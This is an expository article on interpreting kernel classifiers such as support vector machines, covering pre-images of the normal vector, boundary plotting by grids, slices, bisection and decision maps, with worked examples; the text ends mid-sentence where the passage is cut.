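# Mapping a kernel classifier's separating hyperplane back to input space: pre-images as an interpretability tool

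## What a kernel classifier learns, and what there is to map back

A kernel classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into two classes using a boundary that is flat in a second space. This space usually has far more dimensions than the data and cannot be viewed directly. In the original input space, the boundary can curve, close on itself or split into separate pieces. The best-known kernel classifier is the support vector machine, which *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) extended to data that no boundary separates without error.

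Such a model returns a score and a label for each new input, which may be enough for reading handwriting or sorting documents, but scientific users often want more. Golland, in *Discriminative Direction for Kernel Classifiers*, trained a kernel classifier to distinguish schizophrenia patients from healthy controls by the shape of the hippocampus, a structure in the brain. Medical researchers could not tell from the trained model how the two groups' shapes differed. To find out, someone has to map what the classifier learned back into the space of the original data. This is difficult because the map into feature space generally has no inverse. There is also more than one thing a user might want to map back.

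### From readable weights to a kernel

For a linear classifier the problem hardly arises. It scores an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) as

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and the sign of the score gives the class. Each weight means something by itself: if w₁ = 3, one more unit of x₁ adds 3 to the score, whatever values the other variables have. Together the weights form a vector w at right angles to the boundary. If the inputs are pictures, w has one entry per pixel, and a user can simply display it as a picture.

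scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines*, the user guide of a widely used Python library, describes an attribute named `coef_` that holds these weights when the classifier is linear. For other kernels the library offers `dual_coef_`, whose entries belong to training examples and not to variables. In January 2020 a user asked on the library's mailing list for the variable weights of a nonlinear classifier. "There is no coef_ for kernel SVMs", replied Mueller (2020), in *ask a question about weights for features in svc with rbf kernel*.

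This is not an oversight in the software. A kernel, in the definition of Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning*, is a function k(x, x′) that equals the inner product of two inputs after a map φ has carried both of them somewhere else:

k(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩

The inner product is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, so a kernel works as a measure of similarity. The data, such as pixel values or blood measurements, lie in the input space. The feature map φ takes each input x to a point φ(x) in the feature space. This point is called the image of x, in the mathematical sense rather than the visual one.

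All this helps because many algorithms use their data only through inner products. Such an algorithm can run in feature space without anyone computing a coordinate there. Take pictures of 16 × 16 pixels and the kernel (x·x′)⁴. Its feature space has 183,181,376 dimensions, one for each distinct product of four pixels, yet computing k takes 256 multiplications, a sum and a fourth power. The Gaussian kernel,

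k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/c),

has a feature space of infinitely many dimensions. Its bandwidth c sets how far the influence of one training input reaches; with a small c, the similarity drops to almost nothing a short way from x. Notation for it varies in a way that invites mistakes. The parameter gamma in scikit-learn is 1/c, the γ in Golland is c itself, and Hofmann and colleagues write 2σ².

A support vector machine looks for the hyperplane in feature space (a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it) that leaves the widest gap between the classes. In symbols, it minimises ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(⟨w, φ(xᵢ)⟩ + b) ≥ 1 for every training input xᵢ with label yᵢ = ±1, and the gap is then 2/‖w‖ wide. With 183 million coordinates nobody wants to solve for w directly. Software solves an equivalent problem, the dual, which has one unknown αᵢ per training input:

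maximise Σᵢ αᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼ yᵢyⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), subject to αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0

If the classes overlap, a cap C on every αᵢ lets some inputs fall inside the gap or on the wrong side of the boundary, at a price. The solution gives the normal vector w, perpendicular to the hyperplane, and the decision function f:

w = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ φ(xᵢ)

f(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ + b = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b

Training inputs with αᵢ = 0 add nothing to either sum, so only the remaining inputs, the support vectors, determine the classifier.

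The vector w is still perpendicular to the boundary, but each of its coordinates is now a weight on a feature, such as a product of four pixels, rather than on an input variable. With a Gaussian kernel, w has infinitely many coordinates, so nobody lists them. A user can instead inspect the second formula for f, which is a sum of similarities to training examples.

The same reasoning applies to classifiers that don't use the widest-gap rule. Hofmann and colleagues begin with a simpler one that averages the images of each class and assigns a new input to the class with the nearer average. Its normal vector is the difference between the two averages, which is also a weighted sum of images, though it usually points in a rather different direction from the support vector machine's. Any method that can map a weighted sum of images back to input space will therefore work for both classifiers.

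### Two classifiers small enough to solve by hand

The four-point example has two input variables and four training inputs at the corners of a square: (1, 1) and (−1, −1) with label +1, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) with label −1. Each label is the product x₁x₂. No straight line separates the classes. A separating line would need w·x + b to be positive at both points labeled +1 and negative at both points labeled −1. Adding the scores within each class gives 2b > 0 for the first pair and 2b < 0 for the second, which is a contradiction.

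Now use the kernel k(x, x′) = (1 + x·x′)². Each point has similarity (1 + 2)² = 9 with itself. With a neighbouring corner, x·x′ = 0 and the kernel gives 1; with the opposite corner, x·x′ = −2 and the kernel gives (−1)² = 1 as well. The kernel matrix therefore has 9 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else. The four points play interchangeable parts in the dual problem, and its solution is unique, so all four coefficients must equal a single number α. The constraint Σαᵢyᵢ = 0 then holds automatically. The double sum has four diagonal terms of 9 and twelve others, of which four are +1 and eight are −1, for a total of 36 + 4 − 8 = 32. What remains is to maximise

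4α − 16α²

which gives α = 1/8. All four points are support vectors. The squared length of w is 32α² = 1/2, so the gap in feature space is 2√2 ≈ 2.83 wide. Putting the coefficients into f gives

f(x) = ⅛[(1 + x₁ + x₂)² + (1 − x₁ − x₂)² − (1 + x₁ − x₂)² − (1 − x₁ + x₂)²] + b = x₁x₂ + b

and since f must equal 1 at (1, 1), b = 0. The classifier has recovered the labelling rule exactly.

With this kernel it is possible to look inside feature space. Texas A&M University's *Support-Vector Machines*, a set of lecture slides, multiplies out the square and reads off a feature map with six coordinates:

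φ(x) = (1, x₁², √2 x₁x₂, x₂², √2 x₁, √2 x₂)

For the four training points they take these values:

| Input | Label | 1 | x₁² | √2 x₁x₂ | x₂² | √2 x₁ | √2 x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +1 | 1 | 1 | √2 | 1 | √2 | √2 |
| (−1, −1) | +1 | 1 | 1 | √2 | 1 | −√2 | −√2 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 1 | 1 | −√2 | 1 | √2 | −√2 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 1 | −√2 | 1 | −√2 | √2 |

Only the third coordinate separates the classes by itself. Summing the rows with weights yᵢ/8 cancels the other coordinates and leaves w = (0, 0, 1/√2, 0, 0, 0), whose squared length is 1/2, as expected.

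*Support Vector Machines* (Meila, 2023) treats the same four points with a smaller feature map, (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂). The normal vector is then (0, 0, 1), while b is again 0 and f is again x₁x₂. The two classifiers agree on every input, but the earlier one has a normal vector of squared length 1/2 in six dimensions, and this one has a normal vector of squared length 1 in three. Because w depends on the kernel as well as on how the model labels inputs, a picture of w is not a picture of the model's behavior alone.

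The two-point example is smaller still, but its feature space has infinitely many dimensions. The inputs are numbers on a line, x = 1 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1, and the kernel is Gaussian with c = 2. Each point has similarity 1 with itself, and the similarity between the two is exp(−4/2) = e⁻² ≈ 0.135. The constraint forces both coefficients to the same value α, and the dual problem is to maximise

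2α − α²(1 − e⁻²)

so α = 1/(1 − e⁻²) ≈ 1.157. The squared length of w is 2α²(1 − e⁻²) = 2α ≈ 2.31. The decision function is

f(x) = 1.157 [exp(−(x − 1)²/2) − exp(−(x + 1)²/2)]

with b = 0, because f(1) = α(1 − e⁻²) + b must equal 1. Its sign is the sign of x. Unlike a linear score, though, it fades with distance: at x = 5 it is about 0.0004, still positive but only just. (Anyone repeating this in scikit-learn should set gamma to 0.5 and raise C, since the default cap of 1 is below the α that the example needs.)

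### Where the normal vector lies

The images φ(x) of all inputs x form a surface in feature space with no more dimensions than the input space. In the four-point example, x₁ and x₂ determine all six coordinates of φ(x), so the surface is a curved two-dimensional sheet, and most of the six-dimensional feature space lies off it.

Adding or averaging images usually gives a point off the sheet too. The average of φ(1, 1) and φ(−1, −1) is (1, 1, √2, 1, 0, 0). No input has this image, because the last two coordinates require x₁ = x₂ = 0 and the second requires x₁² = 1. The normal vector is a weighted sum of images, so there is no particular reason to expect it to lie on the sheet. In this example it doesn't, because its first coordinate is 0 and every image has first coordinate 1.

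The Gaussian kernel gives no list of feature-space coordinates to check, but for any kernel, φ(x) can be treated as a function on input space that gives each point's similarity to x. With a Gaussian kernel this function is a bump centred on x, and feature space consists of all weighted sums of such bumps, together with their limits. The inner product of w with φ(x) is the value of the function w at x, so w is the decision function without its constant, f − b. In the two-point example, w is a bump of height 1.157 at x = 1 minus an equal bump at x = −1.

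A pre-image of a vector in feature space is an input z whose image φ(z) equals that vector. *Kernel PCA and De-Noising in Feature Spaces* (Mika, Schölkopf and colleagues) points out that with a Gaussian kernel only single bumps have pre-images, so the difference between two bumps has none. *Preimage Problem in Kernel-Based Machine Learning* (Honeine and Richard, 2011) says that for kernels in general, most vectors in feature space have no pre-image. The usual solution is to look for an approximate pre-image, an input whose image is as close as possible to the vector. Finding one is called the pre-image problem.

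Most methods for solving the pre-image problem come from kernel PCA rather than classification. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a data set varies most, and users compress or clean up data by keeping only those directions. Schölkopf, Smola and Müller applied PCA in feature space in *Nonlinear Component Analysis as a Kernel Eigenvalue Problem*. Each component is again a weighted sum of images of training inputs, and projecting an input onto it takes only kernel evaluations. But the cleaned-up version of a noisy picture is then a vector in feature space, which nobody can view directly. Getting a picture back requires a pre-image, and N'konzi and Klus (2026) describe this as a longstanding challenge in *Solving the pre-image problem in kernel PCA*.

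Because w is also a weighted sum of images, the algorithms run on it unchanged, but they may not work as well. In denoising, the target vector comes from projecting the image of an actual input, which gives the search a natural starting point and the experimenter an original to compare with the result. The normal vector w has no such original because it is a difference between two groups of images. Good results on noisy digits are therefore only indirect evidence that a method will find a sensible input to represent w.

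### What a user may want back

With the linear kernel k(x, x′) = x·x′, the feature map is the identity, so w is a point in input space. It determines the orientation of the boundary, can serve as a picture of what separates the classes, gives the direction to move an input to change its label, and contains the weight of each variable. With a nonlinear kernel, these four uses have to be treated separately, and each has its own difficulties.

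The boundary is the easiest to define. It is the set of inputs where f(x) = 0, and it requires no inverse of φ, because computing f is enough to test whether an input belongs to it. The set exists for any kernel, though it is empty if the classifier gives every input the same label. Geometrically, it is where the hyperplane cuts through the surface of images. The rest of the hyperplane corresponds to no inputs, so leaving it out loses nothing. In the four-point example the boundary consists of the two axes, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0, and in the two-point example it is the single point x = 0. With hundreds of variables, the set is still well defined but cannot be drawn.

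A user may instead want a representative input for w, meaning one example, in the same form as the data, that stands for the direction the classifier uses. Finding such an input is the pre-image problem. Even an approximate answer can mislead a user who takes it as a full description of the classifier. The four-point classifier gives z and −z the same score, so any input offered as typical of its positive class has an equally good counterpart in the opposite corner, which a single representative leaves out.

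Someone studying a particular input, such as one patient's scan, may care less about w than about which changes to that input would change its label. Golland starts from the fact that f depends only on the component of φ(x) along w. The ideal change would alter that component and nothing perpendicular to it. This is possible with a linear classifier. With a kernel, there may be no input that maps to the altered vector, so Golland looks for the small change in x that moves φ(x) in a direction as close to w as possible. The answer depends on the starting input, and there may be several ways to reach the other class. In the four-point example, starting from (1, 1), lowering either x₁ or x₂ alone below zero crosses the boundary.

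Finally, the mailing-list user was asking for variable weights. In the four-point example, the slope of f with respect to x₁ is x₂, so raising x₁ raises the score when x₂ is positive and lowers it when x₂ is negative. Any single weight for x₁ therefore depends on the rule used to combine its effects at different inputs. Averaging the slopes over the four training points gives 0, even though reversing the sign of x₁ changes the label of every point. Averaging the absolute values of the slopes gives 1.

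## Drawing the decision boundary in input space

A user can draw the boundary without finding a pre-image, by computing f at chosen inputs and looking for places where the sign changes. Polynomial and Gaussian kernels are continuous, so f is too, and any path from a positive input to a negative one must cross a point where f = 0. Choosing which inputs to test is the hard part, because a user can cover a whole region when there are two variables but only a tiny part of it when there are hundreds.

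### Two variables: a grid and contour lines

*DeepView* (Schulz, Hinder and Hammer, 2019) describes the two-variable case as trivial, since one can apply the classifier at every position around the data and color the background of a scatter plot by label and certainty. In practice, the classifier is applied at points on a grid.

1. Choose a rectangle that contains the training inputs, with some room around them.
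2. Lay a square grid with spacing h over it and compute f at every node. In scikit-learn, `decision_function` returns these scores.
3. Find neighboring nodes A and B with f(A) > 0 and f(B) < 0, and place a boundary point f(A)/(f(A) − f(B)) of the way from A to B.
4. Join the points in each cell into a curve, then do the same for the levels f = 1 and f = −1.

The curves from the last step are the margin lines, the edges of the gap between the classes as they appear in input space. Training inputs with a coefficient strictly between 0 and the upper limit C lie on these lines. Those with a coefficient equal to C lie on the lines, between them, or on the wrong side of the boundary.

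In feature space, the image of every point on a margin line is 1/‖w‖ from the hyperplane, but in input space the points themselves can be at different distances from the decision boundary. In the four-point example, the margin lines are the hyperbolas x₁x₂ = 1 and x₁x₂ = −1. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are both on the first hyperbola, and their images are both √2 from the hyperplane, but in input space (1, 1) is 1 unit from the boundary and (10, 0.1) is only 0.1 units from it. So a narrow band between the margin lines on the plot means that f is steep there, not that the classes were hard to separate.

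With a Gaussian kernel, the margin lines can also close around the data. In the two-point example, f equals 1 at x = 1, peaks at about 1.03 near x = 1.2, and returns to 1 at x ≈ 1.41. Every input further to the right has a score between 0 and 1, as if it were inside the gap. Far from the data, f tends to b, so whenever |b| < 1, a plot that shades the region between the margin lines also shades nearly all of the empty space.

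A coarse grid can miss small islands of one class inside the other. Suppose f is about −0.5 over some area, except that one positive support vector with coefficient 1 adds a Gaussian bump of height 1. The sum is positive within a radius of √(c ln 2) ≈ 0.83√c. A square grid with spacing h is guaranteed to have a node inside a disc of radius r only if h is at most √2·r, so with c = 0.01 the nodes must be no more than about 0.12 apart. Also testing f at every support vector takes little extra compute and catches islands that a single training input creates.

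These islands can be a sign of overfitting. *Using Discriminative Dimensionality Reduction to Visualize Classifiers*, by Schulz, Gisbrecht and Hammer, gives a toy example in which a single training point creates an island. It compares two support vector machines trained on the same data, which included an outlier. The one with narrow Gaussian kernels classified the outlier correctly but had an intricate boundary, while the one with wider kernels had a smooth boundary and misclassified one point.

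For a Gaussian kernel, we can also prove that a cell contains no boundary. The slope of a single bump is at most √(2/e)/√c ≈ 0.86/√c, so the slope of f is at most L = 0.86 Σαᵢ/√c. If |f| at a node exceeds L·h/√2, then f has the same sign throughout the square of side h centered on that node. The user only has to refine the squares that fail this test. L often greatly overestimates the maximum slope of f, but it is exact in the two-point example, where f has slope L ≈ 1.40 at x = 0.

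Plotting software can join the pieces of a boundary wrongly even on a fine grid. In the four-point example, the cell centered on the origin with side 0.5 has corner scores that alternate between +0.0625 and −0.0625. If b were 0.01 instead of 0, the two positive regions would meet through the origin, and if b were −0.01, the two negative regions would. The corner signs are the same in both cases, so the software can't determine which regions connect unless it also computes f at the center of the cell.

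### Polynomial kernels: reading off the equation

With a polynomial kernel there is no need to guess, because f expands into an ordinary polynomial. For k(x, x′) = (1 + x·x′)², multiplying out each term gives

f(x) = xᵀAx + 2v·x + b, where A = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ and v = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ

The constant terms sum to Σαᵢyᵢ, which is 0 by the dual constraint. With two variables, f = 0 is then the equation of a conic section. If the eigenvalues of A have the same sign, the boundary is an ellipse, a single point or empty. If they have opposite signs, it is a hyperbola or, in a borderline case, two crossing lines.

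The four-point example is the borderline case. Its v is zero, and A has 0 on the diagonal and 1/2 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 1/2 and −1/2, along the two diagonals of the square. The crossing lines are the two axes, x₁x₂ = 0, and any change in b would turn them into a hyperbola.

The expansion works in any number of dimensions, and its coefficients can also be read as weights on variables and their products. But a polynomial of degree D in d variables has up to (d + D)!/(d! D!) coefficients, which is 6 for a quadratic in two variables and 176,851 for a cubic in a hundred. A Gaussian kernel has no finite expansion.

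### Slices through many dimensions

A grid with ten values per variable requires 100 evaluations of f for two variables and ten billion for ten. The usual solution is to evaluate f only on a flat slice of input space.

One option is a plane through three chosen inputs A, B and C, perhaps two from one class and one from the other. *Model X-ray* (2024), a method for detecting hidden backdoors in neural networks, uses this construction. The first axis, e₁, is B − A scaled to length 1. The second, e₂, is C − A with its component along e₁ removed and the remainder scaled to length 1. Every point of the plane is A + s·e₁ + t·e₂, and a grid over s and t works as before. *Model X-ray* uses a wider window than the earlier work it builds on, to show more of the boundary.

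The alternative is to vary two of the original variables and hold the others fixed, so that a reader can interpret the axes. But the fixed values may be far from any real input, in which case the plot shows how the classifier behaves where there are no data. *Interactive slice visualization for exploring machine learning models* (2021) addresses this by automatically visiting slices with many observations nearby, and describes the approach as useful for up to 30 variables.

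A slice shows the true boundary within its plane and nothing outside it. This can mislead a user about how many regions a class has. Take five training inputs with three variables: (1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1) with label +1, and the origin with label −1. With the kernel (1 + x·x′)², the coefficients are 1 for each positive input and 4 for the origin, b is −1, and

f(x) = 2(x₁² + x₃²) − 1

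The score is 1 at each positive input and −1 at the origin, so every input lies on its margin line, as the solution requires. The boundary is a cylinder of radius 0.71 around the x₂ axis, with the negative class inside.

With x₃ fixed at 0, a plot of x₁ against x₂ shows a vertical negative band for x₁ between −0.71 and 0.71, with a positive region on each side. The positive class is a single connected region in the full input space, though a user would probably conclude from this plot that it has two separate parts. The half circle (cos θ, 0, sin θ) connects the two sides, running from (1, 0, 0) through (0, 0, 1) to (−1, 0, 0), and the score is 1 at every point on it.

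Moving the slice shows how the areas connect. At x₃ = 0.5 the band has narrowed from a width of 1.41 to 1, and beyond x₃ = 0.71 the whole plane is positive. Areas that look separate in one slice may therefore be connected in the full space. The reverse error can't happen, because any path within a slice is also a path in the full space.

Software can automate this movement. In *Visual Methods for Examining SVM Classifiers*, Caragea, Cook and colleagues (2008) examined support vector machines with tours, which are animated sequences of two-dimensional views. An ordinary tour projects the data, so points at different positions along the hidden dimensions can overlap. *A slice tour for finding hollowness in high-dimensional data* (2019) keeps only points close to a plane through the center. For a Gaussian-kernel classifier with three variables, the slices showed a spherical boundary that the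 projections had hidden. For a polynomial kernel with five variables, they showed that a boundary that looked almost straight in projection was curved near the center. *New and simplified manual controls for projection and slice tours* (2022) lets the user shift the slice's center by hand. In its example of classifying penguins by species, moving the center to a lower bill depth produced slices that belonged mostly to the Gentoo species.

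### Bisection, and what labels alone can reveal

Bisection finds individual boundary points rather than producing a picture of the whole boundary. It starts with a positive input p and a negative input n, classifies the midpoint of the segment between them, replaces the endpoint that has the same label with the midpoint, and repeats. Each step halves the segment. For inputs up to 10 units apart, 24 steps locate a boundary point to within a millionth of a unit, regardless of the number of variables.

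Bisection finds only one crossing, even if the segment has several. With a quadratic kernel, a segment between inputs of opposite classes has exactly one crossing, because f is a quadratic along any line and has opposite signs at the two ends. With a cubic kernel, there can be three. Bisection can't be used between two inputs of the same class, because f has the same sign at both, but the segment between them may still leave the class and return. In the four-point example, (2, 1) and (−1, −2) are both positive, while their midpoint (0.5, −0.5) is negative. The crossing that bisection finds is also usually not the boundary point nearest to a given input, which matters to someone who wants the smallest change that moves that input across the boundary.

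Bisection uses only the sign of f, so it works on a classifier that returns only labels. In *Deconstructing Kernel Machines* (2014), Ali, Rushdi and Ho asked how much of a kernel classifier someone could reconstruct this way. They call the procedure bracketing and the input space the feature space. They assume that the kernel is linear, quadratic, cubic, hyperbolic tangent or Gaussian, and that the m support vectors are linearly independent and fewer than the d input variables.

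Their method begins by bracketing a boundary point to within 10⁻⁶. It then brackets about 2d more points within 10⁻³ of the first and fits a flat surface to them, which gives the direction perpendicular to the boundary at that spot. For every kernel on the list except the Gaussian, this direction is a weighted sum of support vectors:

∇f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ g′(x·xᵢ) xᵢ, where k(x, x′) = g(x·x′)

Directions from enough different points therefore span the same subspace as the support vectors, and its dimension is the number of support vectors. With a Gaussian kernel, each direction also contains an unknown multiple of x, which an extra optimization has to remove.

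To identify the kernel, Ali and colleagues cut the boundary with random planes. On any plane, a polynomial kernel of degree D gives a curve of degree D in the two plane coordinates, however many input variables there are. Fitting a cubic curve takes at least nine points, and the method chooses the degree by a vote over many planes. For polynomial kernels, it can also recover the whole boundary, using constructed vectors that serve the same purpose as the support vectors but differ from them. For the Gaussian kernel, it recovers only the kernel type and the subspace.

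The number of labels needed grows in proportion to d·m if the estimated directions and the extra optimization are exact, which Ali and colleagues assume but do not prove. In tests with 30 variables and 12 randomly generated support vectors, each reconstruction used 60,000 to 70,000 labels and took a few minutes. The vote identified polynomial kernels almost perfectly, and Gaussian and hyperbolic tangent kernels about 80% of the time. On a cubic classifier trained to tell handwritten 2s from four other digits, the method found the correct kernel and number of support vectors (275).

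Ali and colleagues also rebuilt a quadratic classifier that picked out the digit 1, using 60 variables and 48 support vectors. The copy recognized 100% of the 1s, compared with 97.3% for the original, but only 96.3% of the other digits, compared with 99.2%. They call the copy slightly better, but its boundary is in a slightly different place. For someone who wants to know where the original's boundary lies, the gain on the 1s is as much an error as the loss on the other digits.

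The requirement of fewer support vectors than variables is reasonable for images, but many tables of measurements don't meet it, and neither do the two hand-solved examples. The boundary points are also of limited use as pictures. Those from the 2s experiment look like a 2 superimposed on another digit, as expected of a point partway along a line between two images.

### Two-dimensional maps and their distortions

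High-dimensional data generally don't lie on a plane, so any flat slice through input space misses most of them. Decision maps use a curved surface instead. A dimensionality-reduction method first places the data on a flat display, keeping similar inputs close together where possible. A learned inverse projection then turns any point on the display into a synthetic input. The classifier labels the synthetic input for each pixel, and the label sets the pixel's color.

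A two-dimensional layout cannot preserve all the structure of high-dimensional data, so discriminative dimensionality reduction keeps the structure that affects the classifier's output. It measures the distance between two inputs largely by how much the class probabilities change between them, so movement parallel to the boundary adds little distance. DeepView, for instance, divides the straight line between two inputs into short steps. For each step, it adds 1 − λ times the change in the class probabilities to λ times the ordinary distance, with λ = 0.65 in its experiments. A support vector machine returns scores rather than probabilities, so using DeepView with one requires converting the scores to probabilities.

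The obvious way to check a map is to compare its label at each data point's position with the classifier's label for the original input. In their earlier work, Schulz and colleagues did this for a support vector machine trained on three clusters in three dimensions, with one class in the middle cluster and the other class on both sides. A map based on ordinary PCA agreed with the classifier on only 42% of the points, because PCA had placed the clusters on top of one another. A self-organizing map, which fits a flexible grid to the data, reached 99% agreement but appeared to split the middle cluster in two. High agreement at the data points therefore does not guarantee that the map has the right number of regions.

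In their own evaluation of DeepView, Schulz and colleagues also tested points that the inverse projection was not fitted to. For an image classifier with ten classes, agreement was 99.5% at the fitted points and 83.3% at the others. For a classifier of clothing images, it was 98.6% and 95.0%. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a boundary because it runs mostly between data points.

In *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps* (2024), Wang and Telea trained six kinds of classifier, including a support vector machine, on three measurements of iris flowers. They then drew each classifier's actual boundary in three dimensions, next to the surface that each decision map covers. With all three mapping methods they tested, including DeepView, this surface was a single curved sheet. The line between two colors on a map shows only where the sheet cuts the real boundary.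 Wang and Telea could not draw the sheets for data with up to 784 variables, but they estimated each sheet's local dimension and found it close to two almost everywhere. A decision map is therefore also a slice, but one whose shape the user neither chooses nor sees.

Their follow-up, *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, extended the comparison to six mapping methods. The support vector machine's true boundary was smooth, but DeepView and one other method drew it as jagged because their sheets crumple to pass close to the data. The decision tree's region for one class consisted of two separate blocks, but none of the six maps showed both. A method called DBM had shown both in the earlier study, but the follow-up paired it with a different dimensionality-reduction method, and the second block disappeared. Wang and Telea recommend methods with smooth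 sheets, which are easier to interpret even though they lie farther from the data.

*ShapDBM* (Watkin, Archambault and Telea, 2026) tries to improve the map's layout by arranging inputs according to their Shapley values instead of their raw pixels. Shapley values divide the credit for a prediction among the input variables. For a neural network that reads house numbers with 95.3% accuracy, the new arrangement raised the share of images placed in the correct region of the map from 25.3% to 85.4%, but computing the Shapley values took about 21 hours. On handwritten digits, however, the ordinary map was more accurate, and on a set of color photographs in four classes, both maps put more than half of the images in the wrong region.

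The new house-number map contained several separate regions for the digit 3. Watkin and colleagues found light digits on dark backgrounds in some of these regions and dark digits on light backgrounds in others. This difference is a plausible reason for a classifier to treat the two groups differently. But the regions could still join in input space away from the sheet, as the two positive regions did around the cylinder.

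## Testing whether the normal vector has a pre-image

A user can draw the boundary from the classifier's scores alone, but representing the normal vector w by a single input requires an exact or approximate pre-image. For the most common kernels, we can rule out an exact pre-image before computing anything. The quality of the best approximate pre-image depends on the classifier, and a short calculation on the support vectors gives a lower limit on it and often an upper limit.

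### Exact pre-images rarely exist

A problem is well-posed if it has a solution, the solution is unique, and small changes in the data change the solution only slightly. Honeine and Richard call the pre-image problem ill-posed because a solution often doesn't exist and may not be unique when it does.

With a Gaussian kernel, only single bumps have pre-images. The normal vector w of a support vector machine corresponds to f − b, a weighted sum of bumps that never reduces to a single one. All the bumps have the same volume under them, and the dual constraint makes the weights αᵢyᵢ sum to zero, so the total volume under f − b is zero. A single bump multiplied by any nonzero constant has nonzero volume, so w is neither the image of an input nor a multiple of one. For kernel classifiers without this constraint, Honeine and Richard cite the more general fact that a sum of Gaussians with different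 centers is never a single Gaussian.

The normal vector w has no pre-image under any polynomial kernel (1 + x·x′)ᴰ, by the same argument as in the four-point example. The constant coordinate is 1 for the image of every input point, but for w it is Σαᵢyᵢ, which equals 0. Rescaling w doesn't help, because the coordinate stays 0.

With the linear kernel, w is its own pre-image. With the kernel (x·x′)², w has a pre-image only in some cases. The feature map of this kernel has no constant coordinate and sends x to the matrix xxᵀ, whose entries are all products of two variables. The normal vector is then the matrix A = Σαᵢyᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, which has a pre-image only if it has exactly one nonzero eigenvalue, and that eigenvalue is positive.

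This can happen. Take one variable and two training inputs, x = 2 with label +1 and x = 0 with label −1. The feature map is φ(x) = x², both coefficients are 1/8, w is the number 1/2, and

f(x) = x²/2 − 1

The pre-images of w are the inputs with z² = 1/2, or z ≈ ±0.71. But the boundary is at z ≈ ±1.41, so the classifier puts both in the negative class. An exact pre-image of w can therefore lie on the wrong side of the boundary, because the position of the hyperplane depends on b as well as w.

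### When a pre-image is unique

The example has two pre-images because (x·x′)² gives x and −x the same image, in any number of dimensions. The image alone therefore doesn't determine which of the two was the input. If the inputs are pictures with mid-gray as zero, x and −x are a picture and its photographic negative.

N'konzi and Klus prove that an exact pre-image is unique whenever the feature space contains the coordinate functions, meaning the functions πⱼ(x) = xⱼ that return one input variable each. The proof uses the reproducing property, which says that the inner product of φ(x) with any function in the feature space is that function's value at x. If two inputs x and y have the same image, then for every variable j

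xⱼ = ⟨φ(x), πⱼ⟩ = ⟨φ(y), πⱼ⟩ = yⱼ

so x and y are the same input. The feature space of the four-point example meets the condition, because its fifth and sixth coordinates are √2 x₁ and √2 x₂, and dividing by √2 gives back the variables.

The same inner product identifies the only possible pre-image of w, the input with coordinates ⟨w, πⱼ⟩. N'konzi and Klus base a general reconstruction method on this inner product. In the four-point example, both coordinates are 0, so the only candidate is the origin. Its image is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) rather than w, which confirms that w has no pre-image.

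The kernel (x·x′)² does not meet N'konzi and Klus's condition, although they list polynomial kernels in general among those that do. Its feature space contains only quadratics with no linear or constant terms, so no function in it equals x₁ on the whole input space. The condition requires the kernel's expansion in powers of x·x′ to have a linear term, as (1 + x·x′)² does.

Gaussian kernels don't meet the condition either, since every function in their feature space is bounded and a coordinate function isn't. Any pre-image is still unique, because the squared distance between the images of x and x′ is 2 − 2k(x, x′), which is zero only when x = x′.

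### The explicit formula and why it seldom helps

If w does have a pre-image, some kernels allow a user to compute it directly. Suppose that k(x, x′) = g(x·x′), where g has an inverse, and let eⱼ be the input with 1 in variable j and 0 everywhere else. If φ(z) = w, then

f(eⱼ) − b = ⟨w, φ(eⱼ)⟩ = k(z, eⱼ) = g(zⱼ)

and therefore zⱼ = g⁻¹(f(eⱼ) − b). One score per variable is enough to recover z. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) credits the result to Schölkopf and Smola's 2002 textbook. It applies to polynomial kernels of odd degree, but not to those of even degree, because an even power loses the sign.

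Honeine and Richard describe a similar formula for kernels that depend only on distance. For the Gaussian kernel it works out to

zⱼ = (c/4) ln[(f(eⱼ) − b)/(f(−eⱼ) − b)]

In the two-point example, f(1) = 1, f(−1) = −1 and b = 0, so the formula requires taking the logarithm of −1, which has no real value.

With a polynomial kernel of odd degree, the formula always gives an answer, even when no pre-image exists. Suppose we train on the same four points with the kernel (1 + x·x′)³. All coefficients are 1/24, and the decision function is again f(x) = x₁x₂. The inverse of g is the cube root minus 1. Since f is 0 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), the formula gives z = (−1, −1).

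The answer (−1, −1) is not a true pre-image, even though it is a training input of the positive class. The derivation works equally well with any set of perpendicular unit vectors in place of the eⱼ, and a true pre-image would come out the same each time. Replacing each eⱼ with −eⱼ gives (1, 1) instead. Using the two diagonals of the square, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, gives approximately (−1.41, 1.12), which is in the negative class. Running the formula with two different sets of vectors is therefore a way to check its answer with little extra computation.

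Bakır, Weston and Schölkopf report in *Learning to Find Pre-Images* that the formula usually works worse in practice than approximate methods, because exact pre-images usually don't exist.

Mika and colleagues used a related calculation to make pictures of kernel principal components. They set pixel j to the inner product of the component with φ(eⱼ), without applying g⁻¹. For a classifier, the corresponding pixel value is f(eⱼ) − b, the score, without the bias b, of an image that is blank except for pixel j. With a linear kernel, this gives the usual picture of the weights. In the four-point example, both values are 0, so the picture is blank even though the two variables together determine the label.

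### How much of w one input can capture

Since an exact match is usually impossible, the useful question is how close one input can come. The length of φ(z) doesn't matter here, because a user can multiply the image by any constant β. The squared distance left over is

‖w − βφ(z)‖² = ‖w‖² − 2β(f(z) − b) + β² k(z, z)

This is smallest at β = (f(z) − b)/k(z, z), where it equals ‖w‖² − (f(z) − b)²/k(z, z). Dividing the part removed by ‖w‖² gives the captured fraction:

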